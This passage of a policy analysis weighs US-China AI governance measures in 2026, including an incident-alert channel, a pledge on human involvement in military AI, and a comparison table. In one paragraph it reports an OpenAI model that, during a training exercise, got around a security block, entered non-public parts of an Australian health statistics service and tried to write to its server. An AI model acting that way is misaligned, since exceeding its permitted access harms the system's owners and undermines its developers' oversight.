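Accounts of the channel's progress conflict. In early October, Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said he understood that it was already running, according to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Sputnik reported that Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries were still setting it up. Bessent leads the American side, so his account is probably more reliable, although a line could exist before anyone agrees how to use it. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert.

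In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to CCTV, the model got around a security block, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologized publicly on September 28 and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

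Under the American proposal, an official could have decided that Washington didn't have to tell Beijing about this case, because a few statistics files in Australia don't threaten Chinese or American national security. A rule about models that evade their developers' limits would have required Washington to report it. That rule would be more useful against loss of control, because a model that gets around a security block in a harmless case might do the same in a dangerous one. It would also be a bigger sacrifice, since each government would have to reveal embarrassing failures at its own companies.

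The channel could help even if both sides shared very little. Zhang Rui (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, pointed out that after a highly autonomous system causes a cross-border cyberattack, officials would need to know whether it was a malfunction, a crime or an act by the other state. A quick message could keep them from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. A government that feared war more than it feared AI would want that benefit.

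### The pledge on military AI

Bessent announced a more demanding promise on November 20. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 agreement that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no military pledge.

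Keeping people involved could put a military at a disadvantage, because a fully automated force might react faster. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the American military "AI-first". But armies also have ordinary reasons to want a person to check an AI's output, such as catching mistakes. CCTV cited a CNN report that an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material and that American forces were preparing to board. An officer checked the identification more closely and found the mistake.

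That chatbot was wrong rather than out of control. Even a commander unworried by runaway AI would want someone to catch such errors, so the pledge is weaker evidence of fear of losing control than it sounds. The pledge also leaves a lot undefined, including what makes an action "major" and whether approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as being involved.

### The measures compared

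| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it slow or give up something valuable? | Is it aimed at loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Rules and tests for public AI services | Yes | Yes, launches take longer | No, mainly political content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No | No | Partly |
| Cybersecurity Law and emergency plan | Mainly on officials | Very little | Not specifically |
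| Announcement 48 | Registration is; the rest is a draft | Little so far | Mainly protects technology and limits misuse |
| **United States** | | | |
| Restricted access to Mythos | Began as Anthropic's own decision | Yes, sales | No, mainly hacking |
| Early government access to frontier models | No | Up to 30 days | Mainly cybersecurity |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Officials' time | Unclear |
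| Request to pause cryptography research | No | Yes, if the companies had agreed | No, mainly code-breaking |
| November rule on overseas data centers | Yes | Yes, some chip business | No, aimed at China's access to compute |
| Frontier AI bills | Not law | Some would | Partly |
| **Both** | | | |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Political promise | Almost nothing | Could include it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Political promise, by Bessent's account | Possibly speed in combat | Partly |

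Only two binding measures clearly impose a cost on the country's own AI industry. Beijing adopted its rules for public AI services to control what people read, and Washington adopted its rule on overseas data centers to keep compute from a rival. The measures that mention runaway AI are voluntary, unfinished or so vague that officials could comply without changing anything.

### Do cheap steps lead to costly ones?

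A skeptic would say that both governments began with the easiest steps because those were the only ones they wanted to take. The record of earlier talks supports this suspicion. The two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue in 2023, met once in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 agreed again to hold a dialogue to exchange views.

Supporters of dialogue argue that rivals often have to start with small steps. Zhang argues that dialogue is valuable even when the two sides disagree, because it gives them a direct line, and that they can add crisis procedures later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Jervis pointed out that small steps also limit the damage from cheating.

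Moscow and Washington agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and had it working by August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. That promise defined which events they had to report, and the AI channel still has no such definition. The hotline required little sacrifice from either side. Agreements that required more did follow, but the first limits on nuclear missiles came nine years after the hotline, in 1972.

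Other hotlines have achieved much less. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The skeptic and the optimist expect the same first step, so only later steps can help decide between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that fears losing control of AI has a 50% chance of giving the channel staff, thresholds and a duty to report within a year, and that a government without that fear has a 20% chance. If we start with a 50% chance that the government is afraid, that chance rises to 71% if the channel gets all three and falls to 38% if it doesn't. Failure would be weaker evidence about either government than this calculation suggests, because each needs the other's consent.

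As a more demanding next step, Abiri proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. This would go beyond sharing bad news and impose costs on their own companies. Abiri notes that American policy is an obstacle.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could at least name the offices that will send and receive alerts. This would barely affect either country's growth or its position in the AI race, so neither concern would be a good excuse for not doing it.
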